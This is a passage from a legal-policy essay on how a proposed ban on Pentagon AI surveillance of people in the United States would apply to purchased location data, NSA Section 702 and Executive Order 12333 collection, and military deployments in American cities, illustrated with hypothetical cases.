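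The mistakes would also probably be systematic. A model used to find people who move like Reyes might flag a courier who stops at the same warehouse every morning. Running it again on the same data would probably flag the courier again.

A flag from the model still has some value, because it raises the chance that a phone belongs to a suspect from 0.1 percent, the chance for a phone picked at random, to 9 percent. Police often follow up on less reliable tips. The clause sets no percentage, and courts have not set one for reasonable suspicion or probable cause, but 9 percent would be low for the "fair probability" that probable cause requires.

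The 9 percent is also the same for all 10,980 people. It describes how well the model works on the whole group, so an official can't use it to explain why the courier in particular should be investigated. The facts behind a flag might be better. If the model flagged a phone because it had stopped outside a weapons depot at 3 a.m. on four nights, an official could cite that as a reason to look at its owner. On the strong reading, I expect a court would want facts like these instead of just a score.

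The model has to examine all 1,000,000 phones before it can flag any, so even strong evidence found by the scan would come too late to justify it. The clause bans profiling "without" a basis, which includes profiling that later finds one.

A flag from another agency could still matter. Homeland Security, which the clause does not bind, could scan the phones with its own AI and send the Army a list of the 10,980 it flagged. The Army would then have to decide whether being on the list justified building a profile of each person. Under the strong reading it should not, at least without the facts behind each flag, but under the weak reading the Army would not need the flags to build the profiles.

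### Whether the Pentagon should buy the data

The best argument for the Pentagon buying location data is that its enemies buy it too. U.S. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Congress on April 14, 2026 that it had received "multiple threat reports" about adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch Americans, according to *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target US Servicemembers*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026) reported that the targets included forces in war zones. The data can show where and when troops gather, which is useful to someone aiming a missile or planting a bomb.

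A contractor had already used location data to show the military how phones could be followed from American special operations bases to an abandoned cement factory in Syria that U.S. forces were reportedly using as a staging area. The department can hardly judge what an enemy might learn from such data without looking at it.

Netflow also has a defensive use. Nakasone called it critical to protecting the companies that make American weapons. Foreign hackers often work through computers they have taken over in the United States, so a record of purely domestic traffic may show an attack that began abroad. Szymanski, an Army major, argues that intelligence agencies should keep the ability to buy commercial data, under substantial oversight. Under a complete ban, China could still buy records about Americans that the DIA could not.

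But if adversaries can buy the locations of American soldiers, closing the market would protect the soldiers better than joining it. The members of Congress who wrote to the Pentagon in May complained that its purchases had encouraged the industry to grow, and that it had neglected basic protections for its people's phones. Moultrie is right that anyone can buy the data, but the Pentagon, unlike a shoe company, can combine someone's movements with intercepted messages or open a counterintelligence investigation.

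The critics are right about the market, but until Congress closes it, the Pentagon has a good reason to study what is for sale. That reason does not extend to profiling civilians in the United States. The clause would separate the two fairly well, since it would not restrict buying the data, only how the Pentagon uses AI on it afterward.

Even on the strong reading, the ban would allow a good deal of protective work. Soldiers could give the department their advertising IDs and agree to let a model check what their phones reveal. Their consent would provide a basis for each of them. An ordinary filter could remove data from neighbors' phones before the rest went to the model.

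How the clause applies to network defense is less certain. A model that searches netflow for signs of a hacked hospital server is monitoring a machine, and a court would probably not count that as monitoring "individuals or groups". If the suspicious traffic came from a family's home router, the model could still look for the malicious software without violating the clause. The Pentagon would need a legal basis once an analyst asked the model which family member had been online.

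## Communications collected by the National Security Agency

The NSA buys some records but mainly intercepts communications. President Truman set it up within the Defense Department in 1952, and its director still answers to the secretary of defense. A ban on the department's use of AI therefore covers the NSA unless the bill makes an exception, and the U.S. Senate text makes none for intelligence work.

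Three other agencies, the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, receive raw messages collected under Section 702, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The surveillance clause would bind none of them. If it stopped the NSA from running an analysis, the CIA could still run it on its own share of the data.

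### How Section 702 works

Suppose Emre, a freight broker in Istanbul, arranges shipments of missile parts and uses an American email service. One of his honest customers is Ellen Park, who buys furniture for a store in Baltimore.

Section 702 surveillance starts with certifications that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court each year. The certifications describe categories of foreign intelligence. The court has approved four categories: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the international drug trade. Each certification comes with rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the data, which the court checks against the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

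In February 2025 the court rejected the drug certification because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not specify that information about a U.S. person must be necessary to foreign intelligence, rather than merely related to it. The court approved a corrected version seven weeks later.

An NSA analyst who wants Emre's email then writes down the facts that suggest he is a foreigner, is abroad and is likely to send or receive information in one of the approved categories. No judge sees this decision, though Justice Department lawyers review it afterward. The government directs the email company to hand over Emre's messages, which include forty emails to and from Ellen about delivery dates. The NSA now has Ellen's emails even though it had no interest in her, which is called incidental collection.

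The minimization rules limit what the NSA may do with the communications it collects. It may identify a U.S. person in an intelligence report only for certain reasons, such as when readers need the identity to understand the intelligence, and even then it usually "masks" the name by writing "a U.S. person". Officials elsewhere can ask the NSA to unmask a name. In 2025 the NSA issued 4,043 reports that drew on Section 702 and referred to U.S. persons, and 2,000 of them identified at least one without masking. It also unmasked 24,487 identities on request, nearly twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers and critical infrastructure. Many of the unmasked identities may therefore be those of companies.

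Masking protects Ellen only in the reports. Her emails stay in the database, where analysts can search for them without a warrant. Each query must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, and the analyst must base that judgment on specific facts. NSA lawyers must approve any search term for a U.S. person before an analyst uses it to search the contents of messages.

### Targets and searches in 2025

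ODNI publishes these figures each year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| U.S.-person search terms for message contents (NSA, CIA and NCTC) | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| U.S.-person searches of metadata alone (NSA) | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |
| U.S.-person search terms (FBI, years ending in November) | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |

The search figures don't show how many people analysts searched for. Searching message contents for one email address a hundred times counts as one term, but a hundred searches of metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, count as a hundred. One American may also account for ten terms, including a name, a passport number and several email addresses. The report does not show how many of the 7,724 terms the NSA used.

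The FBI's number was 119,383 in 2022, according to the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The drop since then is the best evidence that the rules work. But Wyden (2026) told fellow senators in June that warrantless searches in the category that includes American politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI would not explain why.

The counts also depend on what an agency considers a query. Suppose an analyst opens Emre's messages, which is a legitimate search for a foreigner, and then filters them to show only those with Ellen. The analyst has picked out an American's emails without entering her name as a search term.

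The surveillance court ruled on filtering tools of this kind in an opinion of March 17, 2026, which the government has not released. The Brennan Center, relying on newspaper accounts, says the FBI had used a filtering tool without following the rules Congress passed in 2024, and that the NSA and CIA used similar tools to look for Americans' messages. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing The New York Times, reported that the ruling bars agencies from using such filters to examine the messages of specific people in contact with targets. The administration's talking points to Congress described an order to "re-engineer the filter tools", according to The American Prospect (2026). The Justice Department was appealing the ruling in late April, according to CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026).

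If these accounts are right, the published figures leave out an unknown number of searches. The Brennan Center adds that nobody audited the FBI's filtered searches, so the bureau's reported improvement "cannot be taken at face value".

### Where Section 702 stands in December 2026

In April 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 for two years. The renewal required FBI staff to justify in writing each search for a U.S. person and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval, but it did not require a warrant.

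When the two years ran out on April 20, 2026, Congress added ten days. The House then passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up, and on April 30 both houses agreed to another 45 days, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Senator Wyden supported the short extension after the Intelligence Committee's leaders agreed to press for the release of the March opinion, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The leaders asked for it by May 15, but the administration refused.

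Talks on a longer renewal collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026). Seven Republican senators voted against a FISA extension in early June, according to Knox's *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up* (2026). The House rejected a further extension on June 11.

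When Section 702 lapsed the next day, it was automatically repealed rather than suspended, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The repeal also removed Sections 703 and 704, which required a court order to target an American abroad. The surveillance clause would not replace that protection, because it covers only people in the United States.

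Collection continues under the court's existing authorization until March 17, 2027, and the court can still hold a company in contempt for refusing to cooperate. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk" but that Congress was irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk.

The risk grows in March, after which the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. In 2025, it had about 606 targets under the parts of FISA that require individual orders, compared with 349,823 under Section 702.

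In November, after Democrats won both houses of the next Congress, the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act before January because he expected "a very different 702" from the new Congress, Baratta reported. More than 25 civil society groups opposed adding a renewal to the defense bill and asked for a warrant requirement. Negotiators had not settled the matter by November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

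No federal statute requires a warrant for these searches. A pending Senate bill, S. 3893, would require one, and Wyden says the reform bill he supports would make exceptions for emergencies. Courts could also require a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes a case in which a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI had needed a warrant to search Section 702 data for a defendant's messages. Other courts do not have to follow that ruling.

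### Collection under Executive Order 12333

Ellen's emails might also cross a cable that the NSA taps outside the United States. Executive Order 12333 would govern the NSA's copy of them. Unlike Section 702, the order allows bulk collection, so the NSA could take all the traffic on the cable instead of picking out Emre's messages.

The attorney general, not a court, approves the order's rules for handling Americans' information. A 2014 statute generally bars agencies from keeping such communications for more than five years, with exceptions that include foreign intelligence and encrypted messages.

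Under the order, an NSA analyst generally needs special grounds, such as the American's consent or the attorney general's approval, to select messages by an American's name or email address. Section 702 requires only approval by the agency's own lawyers. The order's rules for metadata are looser than those for message contents. In 2010, the NSA began letting analysts trace chains of contacts through Americans' phone numbers and email addresses as long as they had a foreign intelligence purpose, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013.

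The public can't tell how often analysts search this data for Americans, because ODNI counts searches under FISA but not under the order. When a report draws on several kinds of collection, the NSA can't readily determine from its records which one produced an American's name. A rule that applied only to Section 702 data would be hard to enforce on such a report, but the surveillance clause would also apply to data collected under the order.

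The order may soon matter more. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Republican chairs of the Senate Intelligence and Judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio in June to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, "if necessary", to make up for the loss of Section 702. Such an order probably could not force American companies to hand over messages, so it would not fully replace Section 702.

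### Translating and sorting every message

Suppose the NSA runs a language model that translates each message as it arrives and scores how useful it would be to an analyst. The model then places messages with low scores, such as those about furniture, last in the analyst's queue.

Ellen's emails go through the model, but the NSA probably isn't "monitoring" her. The clause bans AI "for the monitoring" of people in the United States, and the NSA is using the model to monitor Emre, who is in Istanbul. The certification provides no individualized basis for Ellen, but on this reading the NSA doesn't need one.

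It makes more sense to judge the model by its purpose than by whether it reads everything Ellen writes to Emre while he is a target, although a person assigned to read all of that would certainly be monitoring her. If reading her emails were enough to trigger the clause, the NSA would have to keep AI away from every conversation with someone in the United States, and it often would not know which conversations those were. It also could not use a model to find Ellen's emails and delete them, which might be the best way to protect her. Congress already treats searches of this kind differently: the official counts exclude search terms that analysts use to keep U.S. persons' information out of their results.

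The purpose changes if the sorting depends on facts about the person in the United States. If the model ranks a message higher because its American author criticizes U.S. foreign policy, the NSA is using AI to profile that author. The agency would then need a basis for each author the model assessed, and neither the certification nor the decision to target Emre provides one.

### Searching for one American by name

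An ordinary search for Ellen's email address probably isn't AI, so the clause would not affect it. But a model can also identify her when Emre writes about "the Baltimore buyer", and then write a page about her debts, her travel plans and the people she trusts, which is profiling under any reading of the term.

The certification can't be the individualized basis, since it covers a category of intelligence and was written before anyone at the NSA had heard of Ellen. The decision to target Emre is individualized to him, not to her. The approval of the search itself is a better candidate because it concerns a search term for Ellen and requires specific facts. Suppose Emre tells a partner that the Baltimore buyer will accept the next crate without opening it. That would be a good reason to look for Ellen's messages, and it would probably satisfy even the strong reading of the clause.

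A search could have a basis that concerns Ellen even if she isn't a suspect. The FBI used 786 of its search terms in 2025 mainly to protect the person it was searching for, and the NSA might look for messages that show hackers are attacking her store's computers.

So the clause would change little if NSA analysts follow the existing rules for searching contents. It could change more for metadata, because lawyers must approve a term in advance only for searches of contents. The clause would also apply to filtering. An analyst could ask a model which Americans Emre deals with and what each of them wants, without entering any American's name. Agency lawyers could argue about whether that is a query, as they apparently have about filters, but the clause would require the NSA to have a basis for profiling those Americans either way.

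### Mapping everyone's contacts

A model could also use all the messages to map who knows whom, who belongs to which group and who carries information between groups. The map would link Ellen and Emre. If Ellen had also written to a port official in Izmir whom the NSA was targeting, the model might mark her as a go-between, even though she was only trying to find a missing container of chairs.

ODNI publishes the number of targets but not the number of people in the United States who write to them. If each target had one contact in the United States, and no two targets shared a contact, the map would include about 350,000 of these people.

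Using a model to map the whole database is the clearest conflict with the clause, because the model profiles everyone in it and nobody at the NSA has considered whether there is a reason to profile any one of them. The existing rules might not stop this, because the request doesn't use an American's name or email address. A warrant rule for searches that use "U.S. person terms", one of the options the Congressional Research Service describes, might not be enough on its own for the same reason. EPIC's *702 Bipartisan Coalition Letter* (2026) criticized this year's renewal proposals for failing to protect Americans from "warrantless and AI-powered mass surveillance".

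Ellen's contact with a target is a fact about her, as an NSA lawyer could reply, but it can't be a reason to single her out. Practically every American in the Section 702 database has had contact with a target, because that is how their messages got there.

The strong reading would require the NSA to leave people in the United States off the map until it had facts about a particular person, while the weak reading would let it include everyone by citing its foreign intelligence mission. The NSA would hope to use the map to find people like a foreign spy ring's unknown helper in Ohio, and tracing contacts was also the purpose of its old bulk collection of domestic phone records. Under the strong reading, analysts would have to start from the spies and follow individual leads, which is slower and would miss some people.

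### How the clause would fit with the surveillance laws

If Congress passed the clause and restored Section 702 of FISA, the NSA's lawyers would have to decide how the clause affects that section. The bill does not mention FISA. It does not say either that the clause applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which would let it override FISA, or that existing surveillance authorities stay the same.

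The lawyers' best argument for continuing as before would come from *Morton v. Mancari* (1974). A 1934 law gave Native Americans a preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and in 1972 Congress banned racial discrimination in federal employment. The Supreme Court upheld the preference, ruling that a general law does not override a specific one, "regardless of the priority of enactment", unless Congress clearly intends it to.

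Section 702 covers these messages in detail and has its own rules for Americans' information, which a court must approve. Congress decided in 2008 that this program did not need a separate order for each target, and it would be odd for Congress to impose a new individual test in a short clause that never mentions the program. The summary from Slotkin's office also supports this argument, because it lists FISA among the protections the clause reinforces.

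*Mancari* also supports the other side, because the Court said judges should give effect to both statutes when the two can coexist. Section 702 allows the NSA to collect and search messages but does not require it to use AI on them. The agency could obey both laws by collecting Emre's emails, searching them with approved terms and leaving Ellen off the map. The clause also applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", which is hard to reconcile with an exemption for all data from one program.

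The argument for applying both laws is stronger, but accepting it would not necessarily protect Ellen. The NSA could agree that the clause applies and say that the court-approved procedures are its legal basis. Those procedures are a legal basis, but they are not individualized unless someone has applied them to her. The NSA's answer would fail under the strong reading but might succeed under the weak one, so the interpretation of "individualized" could matter more than the choice between the two statutes.

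If Congress passed the clause first and later restored Section 702 without changes, the NSA could argue that Congress had approved the program as it then operated, including its use of AI. That argument would be weak if the AI tools were secret and most members did not know about them. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence on whether the clause applies to information collected under FISA.

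The surveillance court might not settle whether an NSA model violates the clause. It reviews the yearly certifications for compliance with Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, and a model could pass that review and still violate the clause. The court could learn of such a model from the compliance reports it receives, as it may have learned about the filters, but it is unclear whether the court could reject a certification for breaking a separate law on AI.

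Executive Order 12333 does not raise the same problem, because a statute overrides an executive order. A president might claim a constitutional power to ignore the clause, but that claim is weakest when Congress has prohibited something. The NSA also has no court-approved certification to cite as a legal basis for this collection. Under the strong reading, the NSA could not run the contact map on people in the United States whose messages it had intercepted abroad. But no court is involved, so the agency's own lawyers would probably decide which reading applied.

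## Military monitoring of protests and troops in American cities

In January 1970, Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence captain, wrote in *The Washington Monthly* that nearly 1,000 plainclothes Army investigators were watching political events in the United States, from Klan rallies in North Carolina to antiwar speeches at Harvard.

President Johnson sent troops to Detroit during the 1967 riot and to several cities after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. in 1968. The Army originally monitored civilians because commanders wanted to know more about the places they might have to enter. Street maps and the phone numbers of local officials would have met most of that need, but Army agents instead collected people's names. They infiltrated a coalition of church youth groups in Colorado and went to a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington because they thought a local dissident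 might be there. The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s, estimated that the Army had kept files on 100,000 people.

Senator Sam Ervin, a North Carolina Democrat, held hearings on the program in 1971. He later introduced a bill to ban military surveillance of civilians, but Congress never passed it. Slotkin's surveillance clause would enact part of that ban, but only for surveillance that uses AI.

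Some of the activists the Army watched sued, including Arlo Tatum, who advised conscientious objectors. They argued that the surveillance scared people out of speaking freely. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue, because feeling deterred from speaking was not a "specific present objective harm". Justice William Rehnquist cast the deciding vote after refusing to step aside, although as a Justice Department official he had told Ervin's subcommittee that he doubted the activists could bring such a case.

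The Court did not say that the surveillance was legal, and it left room for claims by people who could show "actual or threatened injury by reason of unlawful activities of the military". Judge Charles Breyer relied on that passage in his ruling on the troops in Los Angeles, *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

*Laird* would make the surveillance clause hard to enforce in court. A woman whom soldiers detained because of an AI profile could probably sue over the detention, but one who merely suspected that she had a profile probably could not. Adding a right to sue to the bill might not help her much. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists could not recover damages if TransUnion had never sent those files to anyone, even though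 a statute gave them a claim.

### The rule the Pentagon wrote for itself

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, the defendant in Tatum's case, issued a directive in 1971 to limit the Army's domestic surveillance. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Acquisition of Information Concerning Persons and Organizations* (1980), known as Directive 5200.27. The department still posts the January 7, 1980 text with its other directives, so the rule appears to be in force.

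The directive prohibits "collecting, reporting, processing, or storing" information about people and organizations with no tie to the department, unless the information is essential to one of three missions. The first is protecting the department's people and property from threats such as sabotage, stolen weapons, direct threats and unauthorized demonstrations on a base. The second is vetting people for the military or for access to secrets. The third is helping civil authorities with a disturbance, which requires advance approval from the secretary or a designee, who may give it only when there is a distinct threat of a disturbance too large for state and local police to handle.

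The directive also bars soldiers from going to a demonstration to gather information without high-level approval, unless a commander sees a direct and immediate threat. No part of the department may keep a computerized data bank on people outside it without authorization. Staff must destroy the information they gather within 90 days unless a law or an approved exception lets them keep it.

The directive is in some ways a better rule than the surveillance clause. Its word "processing" covers any tool, so it would include the plain database search that the clause probably misses, and unlike the clause, it sets a deadline for deleting information. But the directive exempts the department's intelligence components, which the clause would bind, and a defense secretary could cancel it without congressional approval.

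Directive 5200.27 has already failed once in a way that is relevant to the clause. After the September 11 attacks, the Pentagon built a database called Talon for reports of possible threats to its bases. In December 2005, NBC News revealed that the database included a meeting at a Quaker meeting house in Florida, where activists were planning to protest against military recruiting in high schools. The Pentagon acknowledged that it had kept reports it should have deleted, and it closed the database in 2007. The directive was in force the whole time, but it lets staff gather information about threats, and they had treated a protest as a threat.

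### Soldiers and the police

The Posse Comitatus Act sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for anyone who "willfully" uses the military to execute the laws. To identify violations, courts ask whether troops regulated, forbade or compelled civilians' conduct, whether they took a direct and active part in enforcing the law, or whether their help pervaded the work of the civilian authorities.

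Watching people usually passes this test because it compels nobody to do anything. In one case that Breyer cites, the Air Force told civilian authorities about an unidentified aircraft, and the court found no violation. In *United States v. Dreyer* (2015), however, a Naval Criminal Investigative Service agent in Georgia ran software that looked for child pornography on any computer in Washington State that was sharing files on a certain network. The search led him to Michael Dreyer, a civilian, and he passed the evidence to local police. The Ninth Circuit held that the agent had violated the act's restrictions because he had searched an entire state without knowing whether the computers had any connection to the military.

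*Dreyer* is probably the closest precedent for military AI that scans a civilian population to find crimes. It gives little reason to expect that courts will deter such scans, because the judges let prosecutors use the evidence anyway.

Congress has also passed laws that encourage the military to help the police. Under Sections 271 to 275 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the military may share information it collects during normal training and operations, lend equipment and bases, and train civilian officers to use the equipment. Section 271 requires commanders to take the needs of the police into account, as far as practicable, when they plan training and operations. Section 274 lets military personnel operate equipment for civilian agencies for certain purposes, including aerial reconnaissance. Section 275, however, requires rules that keep service members from directly taking part in searches,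 seizures and arrests unless another law allows it.

The Insurrection Act is such a law, and troops deployed under it may act as police. A president can use it when a state's legislature or governor asks for help, when unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when violence deprives people of their constitutional rights and the state can't or won't protect them. The surveillance clause has no exception for these deployments, so it would still apply to the soldiers' use of AI. The president's order would be a legal basis for the deployment, but not an individualized basis for monitoring anyone in the city.

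The **Privacy Act of 1974** addresses protests most directly because it bans keeping records of First Amendment activity. It exempts law enforcement records that are "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". The act protects citizens and lawful permanent residents, who can sue over violations. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), the Ninth Circuit ordered the FBI to delete a 2004 threat assessment of the website Antiwar.com because the bureau could not show that the memo still served an authorized investigation.

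The Pentagon insists that its soldiers in American cities do not enforce the law, which would seem to make the law enforcement exception hard for it to use. A department lawyer would respond by citing *Jabara v. Webster* (1982), in which the Sixth Circuit read the exception to include intelligence and administrative investigations as well as criminal ones, and would call the protection of troops an administrative investigation. That is a very broad reading of "law enforcement", and I doubt every court would accept it.

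### Planes over the 2020 protests

In early June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, the Air National Guard flew RC-26B reconnaissance planes on seven missions over protests in Minneapolis, Phoenix, Washington and a suburb of Sacramento. *National Guard used surveillance plane for BLM protests near general’s house* (Marcus, 2020) noted that San Francisco and Los Angeles had far larger protests but no flights.

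At the defense secretary's request, the Air Force inspector general investigated the use of surveillance planes during protests and concluded that the flights did not violate the rules on collecting intelligence about Americans. The crews gathered information about the size of crowds, where they were moving and where fires were burning, but did not monitor individuals, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon use of surveillance planes in protests was legal*. Air Force Times' *IG* (2020) reported that the planes' cameras could not make out people's features.

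The National Guard Bureau should have asked the secretary of defense to authorize the flights, according to Army Times' *IG*. The inspector general also found Attorney General William Barr's legal justification for them "mistaken", according to Law & Crime's *Air Force OIG*.

The inspector general's statement about the cameras would be less reassuring today. Even if aerial images show a person only as a dot, software can follow that dot from a march to a parked car and then to a house. Baltimore's police tried a program of this kind, using planes that photographed most of the city. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held that the program violated the Fourth Amendment even though nobody could recognize a face in the pictures.

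If the clause had been law in 2020 and an AI model had analyzed the video, the inspector general's distinction between crowds and individuals would not have settled whether the analysis was banned, because the clause protects "individuals or groups". A crowd at a march is a group in the ordinary sense, and counting it every ten minutes monitors it. A court might still decide that a head count monitors the street rather than the people in it. The clause also might not have covered these crews, since Guard members often fly such missions under their governors' command.

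### Los Angeles, Washington and other cities

On June 7, 2025, after two days of protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Trump called the California National Guard into federal service over the governor's objection. About 4,000 Guard members and 700 Marines served there under an Army headquarters called Task Force 51. U.S. District Judge Charles Breyer held a three-day trial in August and ruled on September 2 that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act.

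The soldiers' training slides listed twelve kinds of police work they could not do. The department then told them they could do four of these, including crowd control and security patrols, to protect federal property, personnel or functions. In practice, this exception was applied broadly. Troops blocked roads during a raid on a cannabis farm in Carpinteria, mainly to speed it up. More than 300 soldiers accompanied about 200 federal agents to another farm, in Mecca, although there was no specific threat there.

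In a June 10 email that is especially relevant to the surveillance clause, an Army representative told civilian agencies to write "protection" instead of "security" in their requests for troops, and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance". If an agency could not reword a request in terms of "protection", the Army could not carry it out. Breyer treated the email as evidence that officials knew they were getting around the law, and he wrote that "protection" was not the "talismanic word" they seemed to think it was.

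Breyer's findings do not describe any use of AI. The best-known drones over the protests belonged to Customs and Border Protection, which confirmed to 404 Media that it was flying Predators over the city. The clause would not have applied to these drones because the agency is part of Homeland Security, not the Pentagon.

The government's appeal of Breyer's ruling was still pending in December 2025, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025). Trump has mostly lost on the separate question of whether he could take control of the Guard in the first place. On December 23, 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the Guard in Illinois while that case continued, and the Los Angeles deployment ended soon after. On October 23, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that the Los Angeles call-up was likely illegal too. Somin (2026), in *Ninth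 Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, thinks the ruling matters mostly for future cases, because it lets judges review a president's claim that a rebellion exists.

If a ruling like this returned Guard members to their governor's command, the surveillance clause would stop applying to them. In Memphis and New Orleans, Guard members deployed under governors who wanted them there, so the clause probably would never have covered them.

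In Washington, where the Guard answers to the president, more than 2,300 troops were on duty by September 2025. *National Guard documents show public ‘fear,’ troops’ ‘shame’ over DC presence* reports that their public affairs staff wrote a daily "media roll up" on the tone of news stories and social media posts about the deployment. Washington Post reporter Alex Horton told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that the summaries were meant to help leaders understand how the public saw the mission. Government press offices routinely compile such summaries, and a language model could produce one in minutes.

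### A scan for threats to soldiers

Suppose the president calls 400 Guard members into federal service to protect a courthouse in Tulsa, where people protest every evening. The unit's staff use a language model to read every public post that mentions the courthouse or the Guard, about 60,000 posts a day from 25,000 people. A second model watches video from the unit's drone. The only purpose the written order gives for either model is to find threats to the soldiers.

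In November 2025, a gunman shot two West Virginia National Guard members near the White House, and one died.

On the first evening, the language model flags two posts. In one, Terrence Hall says he will bring a rifle on Saturday and shoot a soldier. In the other, Dana Kim says the Guard should be ashamed of itself and that everyone should meet at the north door at six. The model ranks her post as a moderate risk because it includes a time and a place.

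Hall's threat gives the unit an individualized basis under the main sentence of the clause, so the staff could use a model to learn whether he owns a rifle and where he is. Kim has given them no reason to investigate her, although they can plan for a crowd at the north door. The harder case is the other 24,998 people, whose posts the model had to scan before it found Hall's. The unit had no basis for scanning them under the strong reading of the clause, but under the weak reading, the authority to protect soldiers is enough to justify scanning all 25,000 people's posts and compiling a file on Kim.

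The unit could work around this problem with an ordinary keyword search, which is probably not AI. Staff could pull up every post that contains both "courthouse" and "rifle", read the results themselves and use the model only on people like Hall. They would miss threats made in slang or photographs, and they would waste time on harmless posts, such as one from a man selling a hunting rifle near the courthouse. Still, soldiers could do a good deal to protect themselves without having a model assess everyone who complained about them.

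The drone raises the same issues. If the second model detects a man carrying something long under his coat, the unit has a reason specific to him and could follow him with the drone until someone gets a better look. The unit would not have a basis for following fifty people home just because they stayed until midnight.

The second sentence of the clause is the most relevant to Kim, who has done nothing except criticize the government and organize a protest, both of which the First Amendment protects. It forbids AI use only when the use is "solely" for monitoring such activity, and the purpose stated in the order is the soldiers' safety. The sentence would therefore not stop the staff from compiling her posts, her friends and her plans for next week, as long as they were honestly worried about the north door.

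The officers in Tulsa wouldn't have to lie about a risk, because a crowd near armed soldiers always carries some. Rewording a request didn't protect the government in Los Angeles, because the Posse Comitatus Act depends on what troops do. Under the second sentence, the result depends on why they do it, so the wording of an order would matter much more. But the Army's preferred word, "monitor," would hurt its case under the main sentence, because monitoring is one of the four activities the clause restricts.

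A judge could still test the stated purpose against what the unit did afterward, but only if the judge learned about Kim's file. The safety explanation would look weak if the unit kept the file after the soldiers had left Tulsa, or sent it to an office that handles press complaints.

The sentence could also prohibit much less worrying monitoring, because it protects "activities" without mentioning individuals and has no exception for harmless monitoring. If public affairs staff used AI to write a daily summary of what people in Tulsa were saying about the Guard, the summary's purpose would be almost entirely to monitor speech. The staff could argue that its purpose is to improve the Guard's public relations, and that might be enough to make it legal. Even so, the sentence applies more naturally to this summary, which names nobody, than to the file on Kim.

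Congress could fix much of this by borrowing from Directive 5200.27. The bill could allow AI to search public posts for direct threats to service members, require the unit to delete everything else within days, and bar it from keeping a file on anyone who had made no threat. The search would still find Hall, but the unit would have to delete its copy of Kim's post.

### Help for Homeland Security and the FBI

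The clause limits how the Defense Department uses AI, so its effect on joint work depends on which agency is using the AI.

The clause does not apply if the department only hands over data. Suppose an Army drone films a protest in Tulsa while guarding the courthouse. Section 271 lets the Army give the video to Homeland Security if it may be relevant to a crime, and Homeland Security could then run facial recognition on everyone in it. The Constitution might not stop this either. The NSA intercepted messages that Abdeen Jabara, the Detroit lawyer in the 1982 case, had sent overseas, and summarized them for the FBI. The Sixth Circuit held that the FBI did not need a warrant to get them because the NSA already had them lawfully. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* may have weakened that reasoning, but neither case involved one agency giving information to another.

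The department could also **lend its software**. If Homeland Security agents run the software themselves, it is hard to say that the department is "using" the AI, even if the program runs on military servers. Similarly, nobody would say that OpenAI is profiling a soldier's neighbor because the soldier asked ChatGPT to do it. Section 272 allows the military to lend equipment, which might include software, and Section 273 allows it to train people to use that equipment. But if a soldier runs the searches and reads the results to an agent, the department is using the AI and the clause applies.

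The clause restricts the department most when it **analyzes data for another agency**. Suppose a man in a red jacket burns a government car, and the FBI gives the Army 3,000 hours of video and asks it to find him. The clause applies even though the FBI collected the video, because it covers data "regardless of the origin of the data used". The FBI's evidence can supply the legal basis, since the clause does not require the department to develop its own. But the evidence concerns one man, and the model would have to compare him with thousands of other people. On the strong reading, the Army could not run that search until the FBI had narrowed it down, for example to the people standing near the car, although the FBI could search all 3,000 hours with its own software.

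The Posse Comitatus Act might also limit this kind of help. Looking for one man at the FBI's request resembles the isolated assistance that courts have allowed. A permanent Army office that searched protest videos for the FBI every week would look more like the operation in *Dreyer*.

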